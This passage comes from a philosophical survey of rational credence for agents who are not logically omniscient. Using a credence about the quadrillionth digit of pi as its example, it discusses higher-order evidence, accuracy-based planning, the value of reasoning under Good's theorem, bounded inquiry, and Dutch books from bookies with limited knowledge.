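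The credence of the person with the digit is hard to classify as transitional or terminal. Staffel counts a credence as transitional if its holder regards the question as open and has not finished working out how her evidence bears on it, even if she has no interest in doing so. Her example is her own credence that 997 is the largest prime below 1000. By that test, 1/10 is transitional. But Staffel also says deliberation ends when a person completes whatever procedure she is using, and someone who relies on direct inference completes it at once. She may keep her credence for years and bet on it without hesitation, whereas people are usually reluctant to act on transitional credences. If hers is terminal, the usual standard applies, and it supports only certainty in the true answer. Staffel accepts that the distinction may not be sharp.

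In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), Icard takes into account the resources that thinking uses, which Dogramaci's rules and Staffel's distinction do not. He discusses Bayesian models of the mind, which often require more computation than seems feasible. He adopts a notion of rationality suited to agents with limited computing power and, using an account of resource use inspired by thermodynamics, looks for broad conditions under which it would be rational for such agents to be Bayesian. Considering resource use could also help to justify direct inference about the digit, because direct inference gives her a usable credence with almost no computation, while the calculation that would correct it is longer than any yet completed.

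## Evidence that one's own reasoning may be faulty

Suppose the person who wonders about the quadrillionth digit of π calculates it and gets 7, then learns that she gets such calculations right only six times in ten. Her record doesn't affect what the digit is, but it seems absurd for her to ignore it. Her record is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives other examples, such as learning that an equally thoughtful person has drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence, and notes that philosophers do not agree on how to define the term.

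### Ideals that conflict

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues from the example of a carefully checked proof that he would not bet his house on. Let T be the theorem, and let M be the claim that the person who proved T believes it falsely because of a mistake. M entails not-T, so her credence in not-T should be at least as high as her credence in M. Anyone who has made mistakes before should give M at least a little credence, and so cannot be certain of T. But probabilism requires certainty in T, because T is a logical truth.

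Christensen argues that being certain of T would make this person's beliefs less rational, even though she may be able to be certain, since she has a proof. This differs from the usual complaint about coherence, which is that it is too difficult for human beings.

Her doubt about T also makes her credences involving ordinary claims incoherent. Let C be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Since not-T is impossible, "not-T or C" is logically equivalent to C, so coherence requires the same credence in both. But not-T and C are also incompatible, so coherence requires her credence in "not-T or C" to be the sum of her credences in not-T and in C. She cannot meet both requirements if her credence in not-T is above zero.

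She might reply that her proof of T also proves that she has not come to believe T falsely, so she can dismiss M. To test this reply, Christensen supposes that she learns a friend has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, without their noticing. She would be irrational to dismiss this news because of her proof, even if she happens to be immune. But if the reply justified dismissing mild doubts, it would also justify dismissing this news.

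Christensen traces the problem to three ideals:

1. **Logic.** Credences should be probabilistically coherent.
2. **Evidence.** Credences should fit one's evidence, at least on matters that logic does not settle.
3. **Integration.** Credences should reflect one's view of how reliable the reasoning behind them is.

The person with the digit respects the second ideal by accepting what her record shows. She then violates the third if she is certain of the true digit, and the first if she is not. Christensen concludes that the ideals conflict but coherence is still an ideal. Scientists likewise value both simplicity and fit with the data, though they sometimes have to sacrifice one for the other.

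In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) says that an agent with evidence that her reasoning may be faulty has to "bracket" good reasons. Suppose a juror has compelling evidence that Jocko is a murderer. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits the evidence equally well, she should lose confidence because her evidence as a whole no longer points to Jocko. If she learns instead that she has taken a drug that distorts judgements about explanations, the evidence points to Jocko as strongly as before, but she has to set some of it aside because she cannot trust herself to weigh it. Another juror who hears about the drug but has not taken it has no such reason to doubt her verdict.

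Christensen allows that a single complicated rule might specify the best response to every possible body of evidence, but argues that someone who followed it could still violate an ideal. Similarly, a rule could specify when to break a promise to relieve suffering, and keeping promises would still be a moral ideal.

### How 1/10 becomes 0.6

The person with the digit can treat her own calculation as she treated her colleague's report, with a success rate of 0.6 in place of 0.9. She starts with credence 1/10 in each answer, and each of the nine possible mistakes has a chance of 0.4/9. Bayes' rule then gives her new credence in 7:

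(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 × 0.4/9) = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6

Each of the other answers gets about 0.044.

Her credence matches her success rate only because of some convenient assumptions. One is that she began with equal credences. If she had begun with 1/2 in the answer 7 and 1/18 in each of the others, she would end up with about 0.93 in 7. Another is that her errors are spread evenly. If she always got 7 when she made a mistake and the correct digit was 1, her credence in 7 would be only about 0.44. Her success rate must also be the same whatever the correct digit is, and it must apply to this calculation. If she earned her record on shorter calculations, it probably overstates her reliability here.

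She also has to update on the fact that she got 7, not on the steps that led her there. If she took each step as established, the steps would together entail the answer and leave no room for doubt, so she has to bracket them. And she has to go back to the credences she had before the calculation. If getting 7 had led her to rule out the other nine answers, superconditionalization could not restore them when she learned about her record. Adam Elga makes a similar proposal about disagreement, which Christensen discusses. Elga proposes that when an equally reliable friend reaches a different answer, a person should judge who is right by the credences she had independently of her own reasoning about the question.

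Someone with classical credences cannot reach 0.6. If the digit is 7, her credence in 7 is 1 from the start, and Bayes' rule gives (1 × 0.6)/(1 × 0.6) = 1. If the digit is 3, her credence in 7 starts at 0 and stays there, even though she has just calculated 7. Her success rate makes no difference in either case. As Christensen observes, a logical truth has probability 1 conditional on any evidence, so conditionalization cannot represent the drug's effect.

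One remedy is to follow Garber and treat "the digit is 7" as a sentence that can have any credence from 0 to 1. Christensen worries that Garber still requires certainty in the tautologies of propositional logic, even though a drug can make proofs of those unreliable too. He also worries that the remedy counts a proof only as an apparent proof, so the quality of the reasoning makes no difference. Suppose two people have the same record and both get 7, one by flawless reasoning and the other by two mistakes that cancel out. The formula gives both a credence of 0.6, though the first person seems more rational. Dogramaci's theory could explain the difference, since only the first person followed correct rules, but it would have to supplement the formula.

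### Whether an ideal reasoner should doubt herself

Smithies thinks that no evidence can defeat the justification for believing logical truths. His *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* gives experience only an "enabling and disabling role" in logic. In the digit example, this suggests that a poor record doesn't remove the person's justification for certainty but prevents her from using it properly. By ordinary standards, she should lower her credence. An ideal reasoner could always use her justification properly, so she should remain certain even if given misleading evidence that she was unreliable.

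Christensen replies that an ideal reasoner does not know everything, and may not know that she is ideal. A record without errors would not prove that she is, because she could reason perfectly until today and then make a mistake. Finding every theorem obvious would not prove it either, since a drug might make falsehoods seem obvious too.

Suppose an agent is certain of 10,000 theorems but only moderately confident in her ability to recognise theorems. She can infer that she has been right 10,000 times in a row, which would take either extraordinary ability or extraordinary luck. She has no good reason to think she was that lucky. And if she took the 10,000 successes as evidence of ability, she would be like a driver who checks a fuel gauge by comparing its reading with a fuel level he learned from the same gauge.

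Jordan Howard Sobel used a betting argument to defend complete confidence in one's own coherence. If a coherent person doubts her coherence at all, a bookie can persuade her to accept a bet that she loses money on if she is coherent, so she is sure to lose. Christensen answers that this is not a real Dutch book, because the loss depends on a contingent fact about her and so does not follow from logic.

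Schwarz rejects the picture of an ideal reasoner who might distrust her proofs. In his view, an ideally rational person already knows everything that follows from what she knows, so she has no need to learn more by reasoning. If so, she has no proofs that evidence of unreliability could undermine. But Christensen's argument does not depend on how she becomes certain. Whatever the process is, she can get evidence that something has interfered with it.

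Smithies and Christensen can both recommend that the person with the digit lower her credence, and both think she falls short of an ideal by doing so. Their dispute is about whether a more powerful mind would escape the problem.

### Mistakes about what rationality requires

Titelbaum (2015), in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends a stricter view, the fixed point thesis, which applies to ordinary people as well as ideal ones. It holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. He restricts the thesis to matters that people can know without observation, so it does not cover, for example, someone who misreads a rule written on a napkin.

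Titelbaum's only premise is that akrasia, holding an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it, is irrational. An akratic person might think, "It will rain, but it is irrational for me to believe that."

1. Suppose that rationality requires a person to hold some attitude, but also permits her to believe that it forbids that attitude.
2. Because the attitude is required, every permissible state of mind includes it.
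3. So some permissible state of mind includes both the attitude and the belief that rationality forbids it.
4. That state is akratic, so it is not permissible after all.

Titelbaum extends the argument to other mistakes by considering the rule that people should believe what reliable authorities tell them. An authority might tell someone that she should never believe authorities. If she believed this because the rule permitted it, she would be akratic. The rule therefore needs an exception, and Titelbaum argues that the only exception that is not ad hoc covers all false claims about what rationality requires. On his view, no testimony can make it rational to believe such a claim.

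Suppose Greg correctly works out an arithmetic problem, and then a thousand mathematicians, all better at arithmetic than he is, tell him that his answer is wrong and a different one follows. If he defers to them, he will falsely believe that rationality required the other answer all along, so, according to Titelbaum, he should keep his own. Titelbaum admits that this feels preposterous, but he thinks the ban on akrasia is much more firmly established than the intuition that Greg should defer. For readers who can't give up the intuition, he suggests that Greg may be in a rational dilemma, in which every available state of mind has some flaw.

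On this view, if the digit is 7 and rationality required the person to conclude that it is, she should not abandon her answer when she learns about her record. But it is unclear whether the view applies to her, because Titelbaum takes no position on whether rationality requires people to recognise only what is sufficiently obvious to them. If that is all it requires, she may never have been required to accept the result of a calculation longer than any yet completed, in which case lowering her credence to 0.6 would not be a mistake.

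Even without that limit, the thesis forbids false beliefs about rationality. A person with credence 0.6 in 7 need not have any, because she can be unsure whether the axioms require certainty in 7. Titelbaum would reply with a slippery slope argument. If a poor record can make her doubtful, enough experts could make her believe something false about what the axioms require. One could block this argument by allowing higher-order evidence to create doubt but never false belief. That restriction looks arbitrary, but no more arbitrary than telling Greg to ignore a thousand mathematicians.

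Titelbaum's advice also doesn't help her find out whether she is like Greg. If everyone with her record kept their answers, four in ten would keep a wrong one. Titelbaum replies that his norm covers only what people should do if they have reasoned correctly, and that other norms determine whether they have.

### Certain of the answer, doubtful of the reasoning

Another response is to accept akrasia. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that higher-order evidence defeats well-supported beliefs in the way Christensen supposes. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, counts her among the "steadfast", who think people should keep the credence their original evidence supports. They ask how facts about someone's state of mind could bear on an unrelated question, such as how much fuel is in a tank. The draft paper *Evidence* places her with philosophers who deny any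 rational connection between beliefs about the world and beliefs about which beliefs are rational.

This would allow the person with the digit to be certain of 7 while thinking that her certainty is probably irrational. She could respect the axioms without following the awkward advice to ignore her record.

But the digit is a difficult case for this response. Since she knows that she got 7, "my answer is right" and "the digit is 7" must be both true or both false. If she is certain that the digit is 7, she also has to be certain that she calculated correctly this time. She therefore can't express her doubt at the higher level by giving her answer only a 0.6 chance of being right, and can doubt only whether she reached the right answer rationally. Christensen thinks it absurd for a drugged person to conclude from her own answers that she is one of the few who are immune. It seems equally absurd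 for this agent to conclude from her own answer that she calculated correctly.

### A plan to follow and a plan to make

Schoenfield uses accuracy to explain why both sides of the dispute have some appeal. In an example she adapts from Elga, a pilot called Aisha correctly works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realises that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning, and that pilots in her position reach the right conclusion only half the time. The steadfast say she should keep the credence of 0.99 that the instrument readings support, while calibrationists say she should lower it to 0.5 to match her reliability.

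Suppose Aisha thinks about this the day before she flies. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalizing on what one learns has the highest expected accuracy, provided that exactly one of the propositions one might learn is true and that one will learn it. Aisha's credence that she will have enough fuel, given those readings, is 0.99, and her mental state tomorrow won't affect how much fuel is in the tank. So she should expect the steadfast response to be more accurate.

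Christensen had suggested that the evidence might work differently if its content is "I am impaired now", which is not yet true when Aisha makes the comparison. Schoenfield proves a more general theorem that covers such evidence. According to this theorem, Aisha should conditionalize on the fact that she will learn "I am impaired now" tomorrow, which again leads to 0.99.

These results compare plans on the assumption that people carry them out. Schoenfield points out that a holiday on the moon would be more exciting than camping, but is a bad holiday to plan, because anyone who plans it will probably end up moping at home. Likewise, if Aisha plans to be steadfast, she should expect that half the time she will end up with a credence of 0.99 in the wrong answer. In general, suppose a person's judgements are right with probability r, and she plans to have credence x in whatever she judges to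 be true. On any strictly proper measure, she expects the best result if x = r.

The table applies this to the digit. The person plans to have a particular credence in whatever answer she gets and to divide the rest equally among the other nine digits. The figures are Brier scores.

| Planned credence in her answer | Score if she is right | Score if she is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
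| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.29 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Planning to be certain is better than ignoring the calculation, but a credence of 0.6 is better than either. Bayes' rule gives the same result, but this approach does not require her to have credences about the steps in her calculation.

If she could follow the steadfast plan perfectly, she would be certain of the true digit and score 0. But for a digit of π, that plan has the same effect as the rule "be certain of whatever is true". Schoenfield notes that nobody accepts this as a general rule of rationality, because it requires people to respond to information they do not have. Defenders of the steadfast plan can answer that this person already has the axioms, which determine the digit, but this will do little to persuade anyone who does not accept Smithies's view of logic.

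Schoenfield argued in an earlier paper that people who hold certain common views about higher-order evidence cannot accept that being rational means following the plan that looks best for accuracy before any evidence comes in. Her later distinction between making a plan and following it lets calibrationists appeal to accuracy after all. The argument relies on a prediction about what people will do. Schoenfield acknowledges that a pilot who planned to be steadfast might realise that she cannot tell what her evidence supports and settle on 0.5 anyway, in which case the two plans would do equally well. And for someone certain to carry out her plans, the best plan to make is also the best plan to follow. Schoenfield's case for calibrating therefore applies only to people who leave open that their reasoning may fail.

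### The continuing dispute about akrasia

Philosophers still disagree about higher-order evidence, and much of the argument now concerns Titelbaum's premise. In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, Christensen considers the charge that views like his defeat themselves, since people who hold them should sometimes doubt them. He replies that the charge depends on principles that forbid akratic belief, and that there are good reasons to doubt these principles. He returned to the subject in *Epistemic Akrasia: No Apology Required* (2023).

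If akrasia can be rational, Titelbaum's argument for the fixed point thesis fails. But Titelbaum points out that his opponents need the ban on akrasia too. Without it, they have no easy reply to someone who accepts the experts' view of what is rational but keeps the original answer. In the digit example, Christensen could no longer object to certainty in 7 merely because it is akratic. He would have to rely on his claim that credences should reflect the reliability of the reasoning behind them.

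In *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, Knoks proposes treating requirements of rationality as defeasible, meaning that they hold unless something overrides them. Philosophers usually assume that these requirements are strict, so that a person must break one when two conflict. On Knoks's proposal, the person with the digit would have a standing reason to be certain of the true answer, and her record could override that reason without showing that it was never a reason.

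## When a further logical question is worth investigating

Evidence about her reliability matters to the person with the digit only if she does the calculation. Personal Probabilism would not fault her for skipping it, or for ignoring every other logical question. Pettigrew calls this the worry about logical sloth. If rationality requires logical omniscience, people have an incentive to reason, since each theorem they learn brings them closer to the ideal. A theory that permits logical ignorance seems to remove that incentive.

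Hacking suggested in 1967 that reasoning is a way of getting information, and that people often do better to get information before they make a decision. Pettigrew develops this idea.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) traces the result to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

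Suppose a person will choose among several options on Wednesday, and will pick one with the highest expected utility by the credences she has then. On Tuesday she can find out which of the groups of worlds E₁, …, Eₖ contains the actual world, and she would conditionalize on what she learned. Let a be the option she would choose without this information, aᵢ the option she would choose after learning Eᵢ, and u(a, w) the utility of a at world w. Then, by the credences c that she has on Monday,

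Σ c(w) · u(a, w) ≤ Σᵢ Σ c(w) · u(aᵢ, w)

where the sum on the left runs over all her worlds and the inner sum on the right runs over the worlds in Eᵢ. The right side is greater if she has some credence that she will learn something that makes a no longer one of her best options.

After learning Eᵢ, she picks aᵢ because no act has higher expected utility by her new credences, which are her old credences conditional on Eᵢ. So conditional on each Eᵢ, aᵢ has at least as high an expected utility as a. Weighting these expected utilities by her old credence in each Eᵢ and adding them up proves the inequality.

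The theorem is about expected value, so learning something true can still leave a person worse off. In Pettigrew's example, a person thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so she plans to stay in. If she learns that it is not raining, she goes out, and if it is windy she gets 6 instead of 8. But before she asks whether it is raining, she expects to get about 9.3 if she asks, compared with 8 if she doesn't.

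Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that, on any strictly proper measure of accuracy, a person expects her credences to be at least as accurate after she learns which group of worlds contains the actual one, and more accurate if she thinks she might learn something that would change them. This is consistent with strict propriety, which requires only that she expect her current credences to be more accurate than any single fixed alternative, whereas a plan to learn leads to different credences at different worlds.

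Human beings always have to use some resources to get logical information, so Pettigrew adds a cost. A person has to reason if this cost is less than the difference between the two sides of the inequality.

### What the digit is worth

Suppose someone offers the person $10 for correctly naming the quadrillionth digit. Her credence in each answer is 1/10, so she expects any guess to earn her $1. If she can rely on her calculation, she expects to earn $10 by calculating first. The gain is $9, so she should calculate if doing so costs her less than $9 in money, time and effort, and guess if it costs more. Calculating the quadrillionth digit would cost far more than that, so she should guess.

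If her calculations are right only six times in ten, the gain falls to $5. Doubt about her calculations also affects whether she should check her work. Suppose her mistakes are independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong answers. A second calculation then adds nothing to her expected winnings, because if the two results differ, each is equally likely to be right. But a second and a third together raise her expected winnings from $6 to $7.33. Pettigrew's later essay uses a course of dental work to illustrate the general point that a series of steps can be worth starting even if some of them are not worth taking on their own.

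She might also have reason to calculate for the sake of accuracy. Her credences of 1/10 have a Brier score of 0.90, which a reliable calculation would reduce to 0. To weigh this improvement against the cost, she needs an exchange rate between accuracy and money. If she would pay 50 cents for an improvement of 0.1, the accuracy is worth $4.50 to her, and she has to calculate at any cost below $13.50. Pettigrew does not say what the rate should be, so his theory does not settle whether a person may ignore a logical question that has no practical use.

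The number of claims she considers also matters, because the Brier score is a sum over claims. If she also has a credence of 1/2 that the digit is odd, the expected improvement rises from 0.90 to 1.15, although she would learn no more from the calculation than before. Pettigrew allows people to give more weight to the claims they care about, which could correct for this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

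Even without exact numbers, the rule has plausible results. Pettigrew thinks a logically competent person is irrational if she is less than certain that "not (A or B)" implies "not A", because working it out takes almost no effort. He has derived De Morgan's laws about a hundred times, so he would be irrational to doubt them, but a first-year student might not be. His approach also doesn't have to separate obvious contradictions from subtle ones, which caused so much trouble for theories of impossible worlds, because it treats a longer proof as just taking more effort.

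### When credences leave the gain open

The formula uses a person's credences in worlds, but she may have credences in only a few claims. Suppose her only credence is 1/10 that the digit is 7. She declines to pay $2 for a bet that returns $10 if it is 7, because she expects to lose $1. She could find out whether the digit is odd before deciding. The value of finding out depends on how she divides the other 9/10 among the remaining digits, which her credence in 7 does not settle.

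| Division of the other 9/10 | Her credence in 7 if she learns that the digit is odd | Expected gain from finding out |
|---|---|---|
| all on even answers | 1 | $0.80 |
| equally among the nine | 1/5 | $0 |
| all on odd answers | 1/10 | $0 |

Pettigrew proposes that an agent has to reason only if the gain outweighs the effort on every set of weights that fits her credences. In the digit example, she never has to find out whether the digit is odd, however little effort it would take. The proposal is cautious, but it lets a person have fewer duties to reason because she has fewer opinions.

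The theorem also holds only if she uses the same weights to make the plan and to evaluate it. Suppose she plans to update by the weights in the first row. If she learned that the digit is odd, she would become certain that it is 7 and buy the bet. But if she evaluates this plan by the weights in the last row, the digit is certain to be odd and the plan loses $1 on average, so finding out looks worse than remaining ignorant.

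### Reasoners without costs

Pettigrew uses the theorem to explain why logical omniscience can seem like an ideal. A reasoner with unlimited computing power and storage could settle any logical question instantly and without using up any resources. The practical version of the theorem requires her to settle every question that might affect her decisions. The accuracy version goes further and requires her to settle any question whose answer might change her credences. She still needs time and resources to learn about the world by observation, so she need not know every empirical fact.

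This gives Pettigrew his own argument for Smithies's Asymmetry Thesis, restricted to reasoners of this kind, but the two philosophers mean different things by the thesis. Smithies thinks that logical truths justify belief in themselves, so someone who could observe everything without using any resources would still have no duty to be empirically omniscient. Pettigrew's account implies that she would have this duty, because logic and observation differ only in the resources they require.

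### People who are sure and wrong

The expected gain from calculating depends on the credences a person already has, and Personal Probabilism allows the person guessing the digit to be certain of 7 from the start. She then expects to win the $10 by guessing and to gain nothing by calculating. If her credence in 7 were 1/2, she would expect to gain $5 by calculating. Greater confidence in her guess therefore gives her less reason to calculate, even when that confidence has no basis.

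The same problem affects the simple cases that the rule seemed to handle well. Someone with credence 1/2 that "not (A or B)" implies "not A" ought to spend a few seconds working it out. Someone who is certain that the implication fails makes a worse mistake, but she expects to learn nothing by thinking about it, so the rule never requires her to. Pettigrew can criticise her only if she has already done the reasoning and ruled out the worlds where the implication fails.

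His derivation of omniscience has the same gap. A reasoner for whom checking takes no time or effort, but who starts out certain of a falsehood, expects no improvement from checking, so the theorem permits her to check but doesn't require it. She has to become omniscient only if she starts with positive credence in each logical truth she considers. To close the gap, Pettigrew would need a norm for initial credences. A ban on assigning zero credence to an answer one has not investigated might be enough.

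### Whether reasoning is like gathering evidence

Good's theorem treats a calculation like an empirical observation. But if the digit is in fact 3, nine of the ten worlds used to compute the $9 gain are logically impossible, so the $9 is an average that includes outcomes that could not have happened. Pettigrew can accept this, because all ten outcomes are possible from the agent's perspective.

The theorem also requires that, at each of these worlds, the calculation gives the digit that is correct there. So at a world where the digit is 7, some step of the calculation must come out differently from how it really does. Pettigrew assumes so little about impossible worlds that he can allow this. But the person may also leave open worlds where the digit is 7 and the calculation gives 3. If so, even a calculation that she is sure to carry out perfectly is fallible from her point of view.

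Staffel doubts the comparison for another reason, which Pettigrew discusses in his later essay. Sometimes people have to act before they have finished investigating. If every step so far was worth taking, then by their original credences they should expect to do better with their present credences than with the original ones. Staffel accepts this for someone who is interrupted while collecting evidence. But if someone already has all the evidence she needs and has to bet before putting it together, Staffel thinks we would judge her negatively. Pettigrew does not share this intuition. He thinks we blame her only if she had time to finish reasoning before betting, and his rule already implies that she was wrong not to.

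### Deciding whether to think

Estimating whether a calculation is worth the effort is also reasoning, and it takes effort too. Thorstad (2022) shows in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* how this leads to a regress. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can choose between amounts, between ways of deliberating about the amounts, between ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on. Each added level seems to make the description of her situation more complete, but also less like a problem that a person with a limited mind could face.

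Some theorists look for a point where further levels make no difference. Thorstad reports that reaching it typically takes uncountably many levels, and he doubts that the result is very relevant to real people.

In the digit example, the regress is harmless because the person can estimate the $9 gain in seconds and has no reason to wonder whether to estimate it. Open problems in mathematics are harder to assess, because someone considering a conjecture may not know whether a proof would take a week or a decade until she has done much of the work.

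Pettigrew avoids part of the difficulty by treating decision theory as a standard for evaluating choices, including unconscious ones. A person can meet this standard without calculating expected utilities, just as she can catch a ball without solving equations, so she has no duty to go through every level of the regress. But the rule may then be of little use to her when she is unsure whether to continue.

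The standard still has to specify which choice it evaluates. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, held that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense when it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this view assesses actions, deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate in the same way. He discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may still be a good policy, because checking all of them would take too much effort. Any policy that saves effort will let some mistakes through. A person can therefore be right not to check her reasoning on a particular occasion and still reach a conclusion that her evidence does not support.

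### Counting windows

Philosophers who study inquiry have raised similar questions. Jane Friedman argued in 2020 that norms of belief can conflict with norms of inquiry. In Pettigrew's version of her example, a glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building so that she can bid for a lucrative contract. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west, and already knows that Park Avenue is parallel to it. She now has excellent evidence that Park Avenue runs the same way, but drawing that conclusion would distract her from counting.

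Under a plausible norm of belief, people ought to judge whatever they have excellent evidence for. Under a plausible norm of inquiry, anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it. Jane cannot follow both while she is counting, and Pettigrew rejects both as general rules. The first is wrong because Jane need not make every judgment about Park Avenue that her evidence supports. The second would be wrong if she overheard a stranger describing the symptoms of a stroke, because she should then stop counting and work out what is happening to him.

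The digit of π is a problem for both norms too. If the axioms of arithmetic are excellent evidence for the true digit, the first norm requires people to judge what the digit is, however far along the expansion it is. The second norm requires anyone who wants to know the digit to calculate it, however much work that takes.

Pettigrew replaces the norms with the instruction to maximise expected utility. He gives Jane a credence of 1/4 in each of four directions for Park Avenue and 1/8,000 in each of 8,000 possible totals for the windows. Settling the first question would improve her Brier score by 0.75, and settling the second would improve it by slightly less than 1. The gains are similar, but the inference takes a moment and the count takes much longer. So Jane should keep counting mainly because of the contract, and also because she risks losing her place.

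Another way to remove the conflict is to deny that there are two sets of norms. *Inquiry and the epistemic* calls this the unity view, on which norms are epistemic if and only if they are norms of inquiry. Anyone who holds this view and objects to a credence of 1/10 in each digit has to fault the person's inquiry, which may be perfectly good. The paper proposes an alternative.

### Inquiry for limited minds

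Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) develops a general theory of how people with limited minds should inquire. According to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a blog post about the book, he treats inquiry like any other activity, so an act of inquiry is right if and only if it promotes the most value. He also holds that epistemic norms apply only to belief, not to inquiry, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*.

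Pettigrew and Thorstad would give the person with the digit similar advice, because both weigh the benefits of calculating against the drawbacks. But Pettigrew recognises a purely epistemic point of view, from which the expected improvement of 0.90 is a reason to calculate even if there is no prize. Thorstad can count accuracy among the good results of an inquiry, but he would not say that someone who doesn't calculate the digit has broken an epistemic norm. He also has to compare accuracy with other goods, so he needs something like Pettigrew's exchange rate.

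They seem to disagree more sharply about whether extra information and thought can do harm. Thorstad defends quick rules of thumb partly because they save effort, but he also thinks they sometimes do better than complex methods even when effort doesn't matter. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024) explains that simple methods can avoid overfitting, or mistaking accidental patterns in data for real ones. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation assumes that a person conditionalizes on everything she learns and makes no mistakes. Someone who cannot do this may be better off with a simpler method, but she can't use the theorem to work out when.

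Thorstad's most useful requirement for choosing among logical questions is that a theory should be sensitive to what is at stake. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* recommends thinking quickly about less important matters and slowly about more important ones, other things being equal. Bob miscalculated whether a tree could hold a swing. Checking his sum would have taken only a few minutes, and a child's safety depended on the answer. Under Pettigrew's rule, he should also check if he doubts his first result enough. If he is already certain that the swing is safe, he expects to gain nothing by checking. Thorstad's theory can still require him to check in that case, but only if what is best for him to do does not depend entirely on his own credences.

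## Dutch books from bookies with limited knowledge or computing power

A person who decides that a logical question isn't worth her time may lose money to someone who knows the answer. Whether the loss shows that she is irrational depends on what we allow the bookie to know.

The usual Dutch book argument already limits what the bookie knows. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* describes a set-up in which the bookie knows the odds the agent has announced but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. Without some such limit, the argument would count even rational agents as irrational, since anyone can lose to a bookie who knows which horse has already won. But the limit covers only facts about the world, so the bookie may still be far better at logic than the agent. On Hacking's view, a sure loss shows irrationality only when the bookie knows no more than the agent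 about either the world or logic.

### The same bets with two bookies

The person from the earlier example has credence 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C, where C is "A or B". She buys a $1 bet on A for 50 cents and sells a $1 bet on C for 40 cents. The table shows her gains and losses, including those in a logically impossible case.

| A | C | Bet on A | Bet on C | Her total | Possible if C is "A or B"? |
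|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.10 | yes |
| true | false | +$0.50 | +$0.40 | +$0.90 | no |
| false | true | −$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$1.10 | yes, if B is true |
| false | false | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.10 | yes |

A bookie who has read C knows that the second row cannot happen, so he is sure of at least 10 cents. If C is instead in a sealed envelope that neither of them has opened, he might have to pay her 90 cents, as in the second row. If he shares her credences, he expects only to break even, because he considers the prices of both bets fair. Choosing other bets would not guarantee him a profit either. As far as he knows, all eight combinations of truth values are possible, and by de Finetti's theorem no set of bets at her prices makes her lose in all eight.

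By Hacking's test she is therefore not irrational while the envelope is closed. If she and the bookie open it together and she keeps her credences, the bookie can exploit her without knowing anything about A, B or C that she doesn't.

### Eells's objection

The best-known objection to this test comes from Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1985). Eells argues that if a person is unaware of an incoherence in her credences, a bookie who knows no more than she does must be unaware of it too, so Hacking's theory requires only that people not know they are incoherent. Eells thinks this is far too weak, because each person sets her own standard for how complex a logical fact has to be before she may overlook it. Skipper and Bjerring agree, and add that the theory never requires anyone to notice an incoherence, however obvious.

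The objection depends on what Hacking means by knowledge. He adopts what he calls the examiner's view, on which a person can know p, know "if p then q" and know how to use modus ponens, but not know q because she has never put them together. Suppose the bettor opens the envelope and reads "A or B", but never compares her credence in that sentence with her credence in A. In the examiner's sense, she doesn't know that the two credences conflict. Her equal doesn't know it either, so the bettor passes the test.

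Pettigrew can avoid this result because his version of the argument doesn't mention what the bookie knows. The bettor fails if some set of bets loses money at every world she has left open, whether or not anybody has noticed. So she fails if reading C ruled out the four worlds where C and "A or B" differ in truth value. In effect, this bookie has the same information as the bettor but is perfect at working out which bets to offer, which is strange because that also takes logic and arithmetic. The argument needs some explanation of why the bettor may be ignorant of a digit of π but not of the consequences of her own prices.

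Another response is that Hacking never relied on bookies to make people think. He wrote that the classical theory uses the Dutch book argument "to club a man into reasoning" and that there may be a better club. Skipper and Bjerring take the better club to be a bookie with the same knowledge as the bettor. If they are right, Eells's objection applies in full. Pettigrew instead emphasises Hacking's remarks on the value of information. Only Pettigrew's reading gives the bettor a reason to compare her credences, and only if she suspects something is wrong with them.

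Eells would draw the line by complexity, so that people have to recognise simple logical facts but not very complex ones. He also suggests that rationality might instead come in objective degrees that depend on where the line falls for each person. He leaves the measure for others to develop, and Skipper and Bjerring's count of inference steps could provide one. The bookie would start with everything the bettor accepts and be allowed n further steps of reasoning. The smallest n that lets him construct a Dutch book would measure the least reasoning she needed to catch her mistake. He needs only the step from A to "A or B" and some simple arithmetic once the envelope is open, but he needs the whole calculation for the quadrillionth digit of π.

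This measure does not divide inferences into obvious and difficult ones, so it avoids the collapse that defeated such divisions in theories of impossible worlds. But it counts only the steps in the shortest successful chain of reasoning, and a real bookie also has to find that chain among all the others he could follow.

### Existing, being safe and being findable

A losing set of bets can exist even if the bookie does not know that it is safe for him, or if no one can find it in a reasonable time.

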